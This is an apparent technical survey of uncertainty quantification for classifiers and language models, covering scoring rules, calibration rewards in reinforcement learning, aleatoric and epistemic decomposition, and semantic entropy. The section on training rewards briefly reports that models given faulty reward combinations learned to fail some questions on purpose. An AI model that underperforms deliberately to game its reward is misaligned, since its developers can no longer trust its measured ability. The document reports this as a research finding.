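Making an AI system's confidences coherent may bring little practical gain. Repairing the incoherence above reduces the loss by 0.005. Coherent confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 would have a loss of 1.62 if the first claim were true, four times that of the incoherent pair.

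### Matching the measure to the task

If each loss function has its own measure of uncertainty, a system should do best with the measure that fits its task. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove a version of this for selective prediction. They let a system answer only its most certain question, then its two most certain, and so on, and average the loss over all these levels. The expected value of this average is lowest if the system takes the questions in order of their expected loss, lowest first.

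For example, take three questions with expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Answering them in that order gives average losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 after one, two and three answers, or 0.2 overall. The reverse order gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.4 overall. Early answers count in more of the averages, so the smallest losses should come first. The uncertainty measure for a given loss is the expected loss of an honest report, so the measure should match the task's loss. The system should answer A before B if only the error rate counts, but B before A under the log score.

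The proposition assumes that the system's probabilities are right. Earlier sections described language models for which semantic entropy predicted errors better than confidence did. Those results are consistent with the proposition, because a mismatched measure can predict errors better than the matched one when the matched one is computed from poor probabilities.

Hofman and colleagues tested the idea on classifiers, not language models. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to identify types of forest cover from map data, and tested it on 10,000 cases in each of three runs. When the task counted errors, the average loss was 0.204 with the zero-one measure, 0.217 with Gini impurity and 0.234 with entropy, and these gaps were several times the variation between runs. For the other two tasks, matching the measure to the task made no clear difference. Under the log score,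 entropy and Gini impurity were nearly equal (0.916 and 0.915). Under the Brier score, the zero-one measure did about as well as Gini impurity (0.356 and 0.358). A second dataset, of poker hands, showed the same pattern with more noise. The experiments therefore support matching when the task counts errors and are compatible with it on the other two tasks, which is weaker than the paper's claim that they validate the theory.

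The choice of measure often matters little in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, notes that on common image benchmarks most of the uncertainty is among a few classes. The measures can then differ very little, since their differences disappear when only two answers are possible.

Two other tasks call for the part of the uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. Under each scoring rule, this part is the expected fall in loss from learning the true probabilities. One of the tasks is out-of-distribution detection, in which a system must notice inputs unlike its training data. Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested them on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and images from elsewhere. With ensembles of five networks and images from the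 related set CIFAR-100, the log-based measure separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.852 for the Brier version and 0.762 for the zero-one version. The log version was best in every comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. For a network trained on ImageNet and shown photographs of house numbers, one method of estimating the uncertainty gave 0.969 for the log version, 0.580 for the Brier version and 0.857 for the zero-one version.

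In active learning, where a system chooses which examples a person should label next, the zero-one version reached a given accuracy with the fewest labels. It is zero when all the plausible models agree on the leading class, so the system doesn't request labels for examples where the models differ only in how sure they are. The zero-one version also does poorly at detecting unfamiliar images because it ignores those differences. The proposition covers neither task, so only experiments support these findings, and Hofman and colleagues warn that the detection results depend on which unfamiliar images the test uses.

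### When nobody knows the user's loss

A general-purpose assistant can't match its measure of uncertainty to the user's loss when the loss is unknown. A student and a nurse may ask the same question about a drug dose, but an error does far more harm to the nurse's patient than to the student.

The assistant can still say which of two questions is more uncertain if one answer distribution majorizes the other. This comparison doesn't work for pairs like A and B, or for questions where some wrong answers are worse than others.

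It is more useful to report probabilities and let users apply their own losses. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −t/(1 − t). Accepting the answer then has positive expected value exactly when its probability of being right exceeds t. The student might have a threshold of 0.55 and would accept the leading answer to A but not the one to B. The nurse might have a threshold of 0.95 and would accept neither. The same confidence figure works for both users if it is accurate, and no entropy could replace it. But a user who plans to search among the alternatives also needs their probabilities.

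Designers must still choose a rule for training or testing a system. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging the payoffs described above across many thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. For each threshold below its reported confidence, the system receives the payoff of a user who accepted the answer.

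The weights on the thresholds determine the rule. Weights of 2(1 − t) give a reward of 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the Brier score plus a point for being right. Equal weights give c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If the true chance is 0.7, equal weights make the expected reward 0.130 lower for reporting 0.9 than for reporting 0.7, and 0.047 lower for reporting 0.5. Under the Brier weights, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases. Averaging therefore still requires an assumption about users, but it makes the assumption explicit as a distribution of thresholds, which designers can compare with the thresholds of the people they serve.

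### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts questions with checkable answers, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess isn't penalized. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so nothing discourages the model from claiming 100%.

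In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model write an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted the Brier score from the standard reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely to be right.

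Other combinations can reward deliberate errors. Under the Brier score alone, an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24 on average. Adding 1 for a correct answer to the log score (in natural logarithms) doesn't solve the problem, because an honest attempt still scores lower on average than an absurd answer unless its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this if the reward for a right answer is large enough. Tan and colleagues derive the exact conditions and find that doubling the weight of the Brier term violates them. In their experiments, models trained with the faulty rewards learned to fail some questions on purpose, while the sound rewards were resistant to this.

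Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on either mathematics problems or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages from HotpotQA, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table gives accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence.

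| Training set and test | Accuracy, standard reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, standard reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

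Calibration improved greatly on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, calibration error fell by about half but stayed large. The model's confidences in rival answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but to more than 1 on others, so training on a proper scoring rule did not make the model coherent on all datasets.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that RLCR models write before they state a confidence. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained with the standard reward for such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA only fell from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09. On mathematics, a separate model trained to predict whether answers are right matched RLCR's calibration error of 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones,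 with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but this approach requires running a second large model.

Later work shows that RLCR can reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, where its accuracy was 59.5% with the standard reward and 52.1% with RLCR. The theorem establishes which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't establish how well training will find that behaviour.

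RL-ARC also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls with the squared gap between this confidence and the model's confidence in its answer. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. With this reward, the Llama model recovered to 56.7%. For the newer Qwen3-8B, calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.48 with the standard reward, 0.22 with RLCR and 0.17 with RL-ARC. However, with the extra terms, the reward is no longer proper. If both terms had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by reporting 58%. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so part of the gain there may come from this push towards lower numbers.

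Models that choose from a fixed list of options can learn without writing a percentage. The program samples an option, and the reward is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) proves that training on this reward lowers the Brier score on average. It also notes that when the right option is known, scoring the probabilities directly leads to the same optimum with less noise. In *SanSi* (2026), this kind of reward produced lower calibration error than ordinary supervised training in each of three runs (0.093 against 0.099, 0.071 against 0.100, and 0.064 against 0.079), with slightly lower accuracy in two of them.

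A single confidence still leaves out the alternatives that some users need. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR to several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, its lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The lists also took fewer tokens, 510 instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, while single answers from the ordinary RLCR model were right 55% of the time. The list is therefore more useful to a doctor who will order tests, but a single answer from the ordinary model is better for someone who must act on one diagnosis.

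## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

A proper scoring rule rewards a system for reporting the probability that its evidence supports, but two systems can report the same probability from very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one system has records of a million tosses of a coin, half of them heads, and another has no information about the coin. Both give heads a probability of 50%. If the coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the system with the records should still report 50%. The other should report about 92%, if it began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely.

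Before those ten tosses, both systems have the same confidence and the same entropy, because these measures depend only on the probabilities of heads and tails. To distinguish the systems, a measure must also depend on how strongly the evidence supports the 50% estimate.

### Second-order distributions and ensembles

Let θ be the coin's probability of landing heads. A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. For the system with the records, almost all of the probability lies close to θ = 0.5. For the system without information, the usual choice is the uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly from 0 to 1. Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, which is the probability each system assigns to heads on the next toss. If a question has many possible answers, θ is a list of probabilities, one for each answer.

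A neural network normally outputs only one such list. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) point out in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* that such a system treats its list as certain. A common remedy is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Each network's output counts as one draw from a second-order distribution. Because training takes a lot of computation, ensembles often have only five to ten members, and groups this small tend to understate the disagreement. With five independent draws, the average squared distance from their own mean is typically 80% of the true variance.

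### Splitting the total entropy

Uncertainty is aleatoric if more knowledge would not remove it and epistemic if it would. Someone who knew θ exactly still could not predict the toss of a fair coin, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. The standard way to separate the two starts from the entropy of the average prediction.

Write p_m for the distribution from model m and p̄ for the average over M models. Since p̄ is an average, its entropy is

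H(p̄) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log₂ p̄(y).

Replacing −log₂ p̄(y) with −log₂ p_m(y) + log₂[p_m(y)/p̄(y)] gives

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y p_m(y) log₂[p_m(y)/p̄(y)].

The average entropy of the models' predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remaining term is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the expected fall in entropy from learning which model is right, and is zero only if all the models agree. For example, if one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

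For a continuous θ, integrals replace the averages. Under the uniform distribution, the expected entropy is

2 × ∫₀¹ −θ log₂ θ dθ = 2 × 1/(4 ln 2) = 0.72 bits,

so the total splits as 1 = 0.72 + 0.28. For the coin known to be fair, it splits as 1 = 1 + 0. A third system might have learned that the coin always lands the same way, but not which way. Its second-order distribution is an even mixture of "always heads" and "always tails". Neither possibility has any entropy, so the split is 1 = 0 + 1.

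A system with no information about the coin has 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while one that has narrowed θ to two values has 1 bit.

### Six axioms

That result is one of several that led Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, to question the standard split. They proposed six axioms:

- A0: Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
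- A1: Epistemic uncertainty is zero when all the second-order probability is on a single θ.
- A2: Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when the second-order distribution is uniform.
- A3: Spreading out the second-order distribution without changing its mean never lowers epistemic or total uncertainty. A strict version requires both to rise.
- A4: Moving the second-order distribution towards even probabilities, without changing its shape, never lowers aleatoric or total uncertainty. Again, a strict version requires both to rise.
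- A5: Moving the second-order distribution without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same.

Mutual information violates A2 because it is higher for the mixture than for the uniform distribution. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Total entropy violates the strict version of A3 because it depends only on the mean of the second-order distribution, which is 0.5 for all three coins.

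Mutual information also violates A5. Wimmer and colleagues compare a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85, and give the epistemic uncertainty as 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The second figure seems to be a mistake, as the formula gives 0.043. That is still a violation, and it grows as the distribution moves closer to 0 or 1. A uniform distribution from 0.6 to 1 has 0.068 bits. This happens because the log score gives more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 50% and 51%.

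The paper's claim that mutual information also violates A3 is wrong. Spreading out θ around the same mean leaves total entropy unchanged and lowers expected entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is total entropy minus expected entropy, so it must rise. The paper's example moves from an even mixture of 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform distribution, which changes the mean of θ from 0.70 to 0.50, so A3 doesn't apply.

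A deeper problem with the list is that A2 and the strict version of A3 contradict each other. Replacing each θ in the uniform distribution with 1 with probability θ, and with 0 otherwise, produces the mixture of "always heads" and "always tails". The mean stays at 0.5, so this is a spread of the kind A3 describes. Strict A3 therefore requires the mixture to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but A2 requires the uniform distribution to have the most. Under the weak version of A3, the two must have equal epistemic uncertainty. So no measure that satisfies even the weak axioms can match the intuition behind the criticism, that the uninformed system has more epistemic uncertainty than the system that has narrowed θ down to two values.

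Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. They argue that if a system starts with no knowledge, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both have the same maximum, nothing is left for aleatoric uncertainty, even if the process is noisy. The reply is that the unknown coin's aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72 bits is only an average over the coins it might be. The true figure could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so Wimmer and colleagues are right that the average shouldn't be read as a fact about the coin.

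To illustrate the point, they trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs, using ensembles of ten networks and networks with another approximation of the second-order distribution. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, though the images were no less noisy. When they reduced the images to a few pixels, the aleatoric estimate rose, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed. The falling aleatoric estimate is less damaging than they suggest. If a system starts from the uniform distribution and then learns that a coin always lands heads, its aleatoric estimate also falls, from 0.72 to 0.

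### Variances and sets of probabilities

In the terms of *Uncertainty as expected loss*, the standard split uses the log score, and using the Brier score gives a different split. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) turn a question with many possible answers into one yes-or-no question per answer. For each yes-or-no question, the total uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, the aleatoric part is the average of θ(1 − θ), and the epistemic part is the variance of θ, where θ is the probability of "yes". Adding each of these quantities over all the answers gives the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for the whole question.

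The separate figures can be useful on their own. For one medical scan, the ensemble had little uncertainty about melanoma but high uncertainty of both kinds about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could therefore ask doctors to label more examples of just those two diseases.

The variance measures satisfy A5, since shifting a distribution doesn't change its variance. Sale and colleagues also claim that they satisfy the strict version of A3, but only the epistemic part can, because the total variance depends only on the mean. The epistemic part still fails A2, since θ has a variance of 1/12 under the uniform distribution and 1/4 under the mixture. When Sale and colleagues let classifiers abstain on photographs, the total variance worked about as well as entropy.

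A more radical alternative is to drop the second-order probabilities and keep only a set of distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty by distances within such a set and from the set to certainty. For a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between a and b, their measures are

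total = min(1 − a, b),

lowest aleatoric = min(a, 1 − b),

epistemic = (b − a)/2.

They treat aleatoric uncertainty as a range because some distributions in the set can be more random than others. The formula gives the lower end of that range. The table compares all three approaches.

| Information about the coin | Entropy: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Variance: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Set: total, lowest aleatoric, epistemic |
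|---|---|---|---|
| It is fair | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.25 = 0.25 + 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| None | 1 = 0.72 + 0.28 | 0.25 = 0.17 + 0.08 | 1, 0, 0.5 |
| It always lands the same way | 1 = 0 + 1 | 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 | 1, 0, 0.5 |

Only the set measures give the unknown coin more total uncertainty than the fair one. But they don't distinguish between the last two rows, because the method requires a set to include every weighted average of its members, and the weighted averages of 0 and 1 fill the whole interval from 0 to 1.

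González-García and colleagues tested abstention on 59 datasets with at most ten classes. They scored each measure by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of cases refused, where higher is better. Their epistemic measure scored 86.8, compared with 79.5 for the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. An older measure based on Hartley entropy scored 87.1 but took about 2,000 times as long to compute. Total uncertainty scored 88.6 and aleatoric uncertainty 89.2, so the epistemic part alone was a worse guide to when to abstain. They acknowledge that their method is sensitive to extreme members. A single badly trained network can widen the set, and adding good networks doesn't narrow it.

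### Which axioms survive

In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) argue that the axioms constrain the choice of loss, not the uncertainty measure. The choice of a strictly proper loss then determines the measures. The expected loss splits into the models' average entropy, their disagreement, and a gap between the average model and the truth. The disagreement is mutual information under the log score and variance under squared error. The gap can't be computed without knowing the truth, so models that all agree on a falsehood have no epistemic uncertainty by either measure.

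Equal changes in probability matter equally under squared error but not under the log score, so accepting A5 amounts to preferring squared error to the log score. A doctor who cares whether a drug's fatal side effect has a probability of 0.1% or 1% has good reason to reject A5.

The argument is weaker for A2. Under every strictly proper loss, spreading θ out to 0 and 1 lowers the aleatoric part and leaves the total unchanged, so the mixture always has more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution. A2 is therefore incompatible with all of these losses and gives no reason to favour one over another. The strict version of A3 fails in the same way for total uncertainty.

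I would keep A0, A1 and the part of A3 that concerns epistemic uncertainty, and treat A5 as optional. A4 is reasonable, though expected entropy can violate it when the second-order distribution is lopsided. I would drop A2, at least for epistemic uncertainty. If the coin always lands the same way, one toss reveals the result of every later toss. For the unknown coin, one toss only moves the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 and the entropy from 1 bit to 0.92. A measure of how much knowledge would improve predictions should therefore be higher for the coin that always lands the same way. Measuring ignorance itself requires a different kind of measure.

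Even with a fixed loss, which uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on what the operator deploys. Alamri and colleagues point out that if the operator will use only one of the two models that give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the 0.53 bits of disagreement between them are uncertainty about which to use. If the operator deploys the average of the two as a single system, those 0.53 bits become part of that system's ordinary entropy.

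### Ambiguous questions and unknown facts

Suppose a language model, when asked for the capital of Georgia, answers "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half. Asked when a certain village bridge opened, it answers "1843" half the time and "1848" the other half. Both answer distributions are the same as for question B. The answers about Georgia vary because the model has learned both capitals and the question doesn't specify whether Georgia is the country or the US state. The question about the bridge is clear, but the answers vary because the model doesn't know when it opened. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes both causes.

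No function of the answer distribution, including the top probability and every entropy in the earlier sections, can separate these cases, because the distribution is the same in both. Tim Tomov and colleagues (2025), cited in *ProbabilityBench* (2026), state their conclusion in the title of their paper, *The illusion of certainty: Uncertainty quantification for LLMs fails under ambiguity*.

An ensemble doesn't necessarily help. If one model always answers "Tbilisi" and another always answers "Atlanta", the mutual information is 1 bit, the same as for two models that have each memorised a different year for the bridge. Ensembles of large language models also take a lot of compute. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) estimates the epistemic part with an approximation, which it describes as the only practical variance-based method at that scale.

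Another approach varies the question instead of the model. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) rewords the question several times. It counts the spread between wordings as epistemic and the average spread within a wording as aleatoric. A 2024 method by Hou and colleagues, described in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), generates clarified versions of the question and combines the answers. The table shows how the one bit of total entropy would divide under each method if rewording left the Georgia question ambiguous and clarifying it gave "the country" and "the US state".

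| Question | Within rewordings | Between rewordings | Within clarifications | Between clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Georgia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Year of the bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rewording labels both questions "aleatoric", although looking up the bridge would remove all doubt about it. Clarification distinguishes the two questions, but it reverses the usual meaning of the two terms. The spread between versions, again a mutual information, now comes from the question, and the spread within them comes mostly from missing knowledge. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine which part is epistemic. Clarification also depends on the model that writes the clarified versions, and it misses the ambiguity if that model writes no version about the US state.

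Some researchers doubt that the two categories suit chatbots. According to *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that in open-ended conversation the classical definitions "contradict each other and lose their meaning". Suppose a user asks for the capital of Georgia without saying whether they mean the country or the US state. If the system must answer the question as it stands, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because knowing more about capitals won't reveal which Georgia the user meant. If the system can ask, one reply removes the uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 defence of the distinction by Sale and others, who blame the current mathematics instead. I think the distinction is still useful if designers specify which actions could reduce the uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* takes a step towards this by separating ambiguous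 input, gaps in knowledge and the randomness of sampling.

### One number or two

A single probability is enough for a user who must accept or reject an answer now. If the probability of heads is judged to be 50%, a bet on the next coin toss has the same expected value whether the coin is known to be fair or its bias is unknown, so doubt about the 50% shouldn't change the decision.

A second number is useful when the user or the system can learn more before deciding. Suppose a correct guess about the next toss pays $1. Without more information, the expected payoff is $0.50 for all three coins. Learning θ first would leave it at $0.50 for the fair coin, but raise it to $0.75 for the unknown coin and to $1 for the coin that always lands the same way. A system should pay up to $0.25 to learn the bias of the unknown coin and nothing to learn that of the fair one. Reporting 50% confidence for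 both coins would hide this difference.

For language models, the more useful second number is often the probability that the system has understood the question as the user meant it. If the system is 99% sure of each capital but only 50% sure which Georgia the user means, its confidence in "Tbilisi" is 0.5 × 0.99, or about 50%. For the bridge, the system is certain what the question means but only 50% sure of the year, so its confidence is 1 × 0.5, or 50%. The system should ask which Georgia the user means, but it should look up the bridge. It could also answer "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" with a confidence of at least about 98%, whereas "1843 or 1848" doesn't tell the user the year.

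One way to get such a number is to ask the model. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for the probability that a question is ambiguous, for example because a name could refer to several things. The reply is another stated confidence, and it may not match how often users actually mean something else. Developers could test it by asking users what they meant. Similarly, they could test an epistemic score by giving the model the missing document and measuring how much its answers change.

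## Measures for free text

The entropies and scoring rules in the earlier sections require a list of distinct answers with a probability for each. A language model that writes free text assigns probabilities to strings. To apply those measures to free text, one must decide which strings count as the same answer and usually estimate the probabilities from a few samples.

### Entropy over strings

Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" half the time and "It is Paris" the other half. Entropy over strings treats these as two outcomes and gives 1 bit, the same as for question B, although both strings mean the same thing.

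The chain rule shows how large this error is. A string determines its meaning, so

H(string) = H(meaning) + H(string given meaning),

and only the first term concerns the answer. Take the earlier question about when a village bridge opened, and suppose ten samples contain "1843" three times, "It opened in 1843" twice, "In 1843" once, "1848" twice, "In 1848" once and "1834" once. The entropy over strings is 2.45 bits, of which 1.15 bits come from the wording.

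Sequence probability, the product of a response's token probabilities, also falls with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token response gets 0.81 and a ten-token response gets 0.35. The length-normalised version takes the N-th root of this product for a response of N tokens, which gives 0.9 for both. But this can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If a ten-token response contains a year with a probability of 0.5 and the other nine tokens each have 0.99, the sequence probability is 0.46 and the length-normalised score is 0.92. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) describes two methods, MARS and TokenSAR, that give more weight to tokens that contribute more to the meaning.

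Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token probabilities at one position, usually averaged over the response. Researchers can compute it over the whole vocabulary, over the few most likely tokens, or only over the labels of the answer options. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) compared these variants with how much people disagreed on 38 survey questions that have no right answer. Entropy over the ten most likely tokens matched human disagreement better in larger models. This could help a designer who wants a score to match people's sense of doubt, but it isn't evidence that the score predicts errors.

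A simpler proposal uses only the probability of the most likely response. Under zero-one loss, uncertainty is 1 minus this probability. On this basis, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues argued in 2024 that one response, generated by always picking the most likely token, is enough to estimate uncertainty. They reported that its sequence probability did as well as scores that need many samples. This measure takes little compute, but it still depends on how the response is worded.

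### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Semantic entropy removes the wording term by counting meanings. The calculation has four steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. In the usual test, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes, two answers belong together if each entails the other. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, makes the decision. "It opened in 1843" entails "It opened in the 1840s" but not the reverse, so those two stay apart.
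3. Estimate each group's probability, either as its share of the samples or by adding up the sequence probabilities of its members.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy over the groups.

The ten answers about the bridge form groups of 6, 3 and 1. The terms −p log₂ p are 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33, so the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits.

The agreement rate is the share of samples that have the same meaning as the reported answer. It is 0.6 for "1843" and 0.3 for "1848", while the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits whichever year the system reports. The agreement rate is therefore a confidence in a particular answer, while semantic entropy measures uncertainty across all the samples. If ten answers split 6 and 4, the leading answer would still have an agreement rate of 0.6, but the semantic entropy would be 0.97 bits.

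Published figures for semantic entropy are not always comparable. Soudani and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, average −log P over the groups with equal weight instead of weighting each group by its probability. For the bridge, that average is 1.93 bits if the group probabilities are shares of the samples. If the group probabilities are instead sums of sequence probabilities, which shrink as answers get longer, the average has no fixed upper limit. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found values above 100.

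### Degrees of similarity

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different, but some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. Similarity-based measures score how similar each pair of answers is, from 0 to 1. One of them, the von Neumann entropy, comes from quantum physics. It equals −Σ λ log₂ λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities divided by the number of answers.

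If answers to the bridge question have a similarity of 1 within a group and 0 otherwise, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their entropy equals the semantic entropy. If "1843" and "1848" have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues become 0.71, 0.19 and 0.10, and the entropy falls to 1.14 bits. This adjustment makes sense only if a small error does less harm than a large one, which may be true for a tourist but not for a quiz contestant who needs the exact year.

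Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed other scores based on the same similarities, including a degree score, which is 1 minus the average similarity, and an eigenvalue score. When similarity is all-or-nothing, the degree score is the quadratic entropy, 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the eigenvalue score is the number of groups, 3, whose logarithm is the Hartley entropy. Choosing between these scores therefore partly means choosing the entropy's order, which has the consequences for questions A and B described in earlier sections.

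### What a few samples miss

Ten samples rarely show the whole answer distribution. If a model's answers follow the probabilities of question A, the true entropy is 1.77 bits, but the entropy computed from samples averages 1.43 bits with ten samples and 1.16 bits with five. The average is always too low unless the model has only one answer, because entropy is concave.

Statisticians have several corrections for this. One, which the psychologist George Miller published in 1955, adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits when N samples contain K distinct answers. For the bridge, it adds 0.14 bits, giving 1.44. Another, which Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen described in 2003, uses the Good–Turing estimate, which takes the share of samples whose answer appears exactly once as an estimate of the total probability of unseen answers. For the bridge, only "1834" appears once, so the estimate is 10%. The correction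 therefore scales the observed shares down to a total of 0.9, then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the probability that the samples would include that answer. This gives 1.53 bits.

Neither correction helps when all the samples agree, because both then give an entropy of 0 even if another answer was possible. If a rival answer has a probability of 10%, ten samples will all miss it about a third of the time, and three samples will all miss it 73% of the time.

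With few samples, the agreement rate also tends to be too high, because a system usually reports whichever answer came up most, and chance may have inflated that answer's share. On question B, each answer has a true probability of 0.5, but the leading answer's share in ten samples averages 0.62. For an answer fixed before sampling, the agreement rate is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

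According to Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, researchers at the University of Miami also estimate the probability of answers a model could have given but didn't. They combine this estimate with a check on whether token probabilities stay stable under small changes. In 116 experiments with Mistral, Falcon and Llama models, the method beat the team's earlier approaches, but this result doesn't show how it compares with ordinary semantic entropy.

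*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds small random changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the preceding tokens, and measures how much the probability of each generated token varies. One change covers a whole response, so the method can mark doubtful places in a chain of reasoning without sampling new answers.

### Which measures predict errors

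Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 and found that it predicted errors on trivia and reading questions better than entropy over strings. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature*. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when it judges its own answer. The test used short answers from models such as Llama 2, so later researchers have had to check whether the advantage holds for newer models and longer text.

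*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these checks, with 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of expert science questions. Of the four measures applied to the same responses, only the agreement rate over ten samples was well calibrated. The other three were stated confidence, P(True), and claim-conditioned probability, which is based on whether likely alternative tokens would have changed the meaning.

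The design limits what this result covers. For multiple-choice questions, the model judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, so the agreement rate measures confidence in a verdict on a proposed answer, not in an answer the model generated itself. The rate also covers only the final verdict, which a response can get right through faulty steps. Müller and colleagues judged the measures by calibration, not by how well each measure ranks right answers above wrong ones.

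They also tested the probabilities of the answer letters. Many models trained as assistants put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it was right. Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and had equally extreme probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options and kept a useful spread of probabilities.

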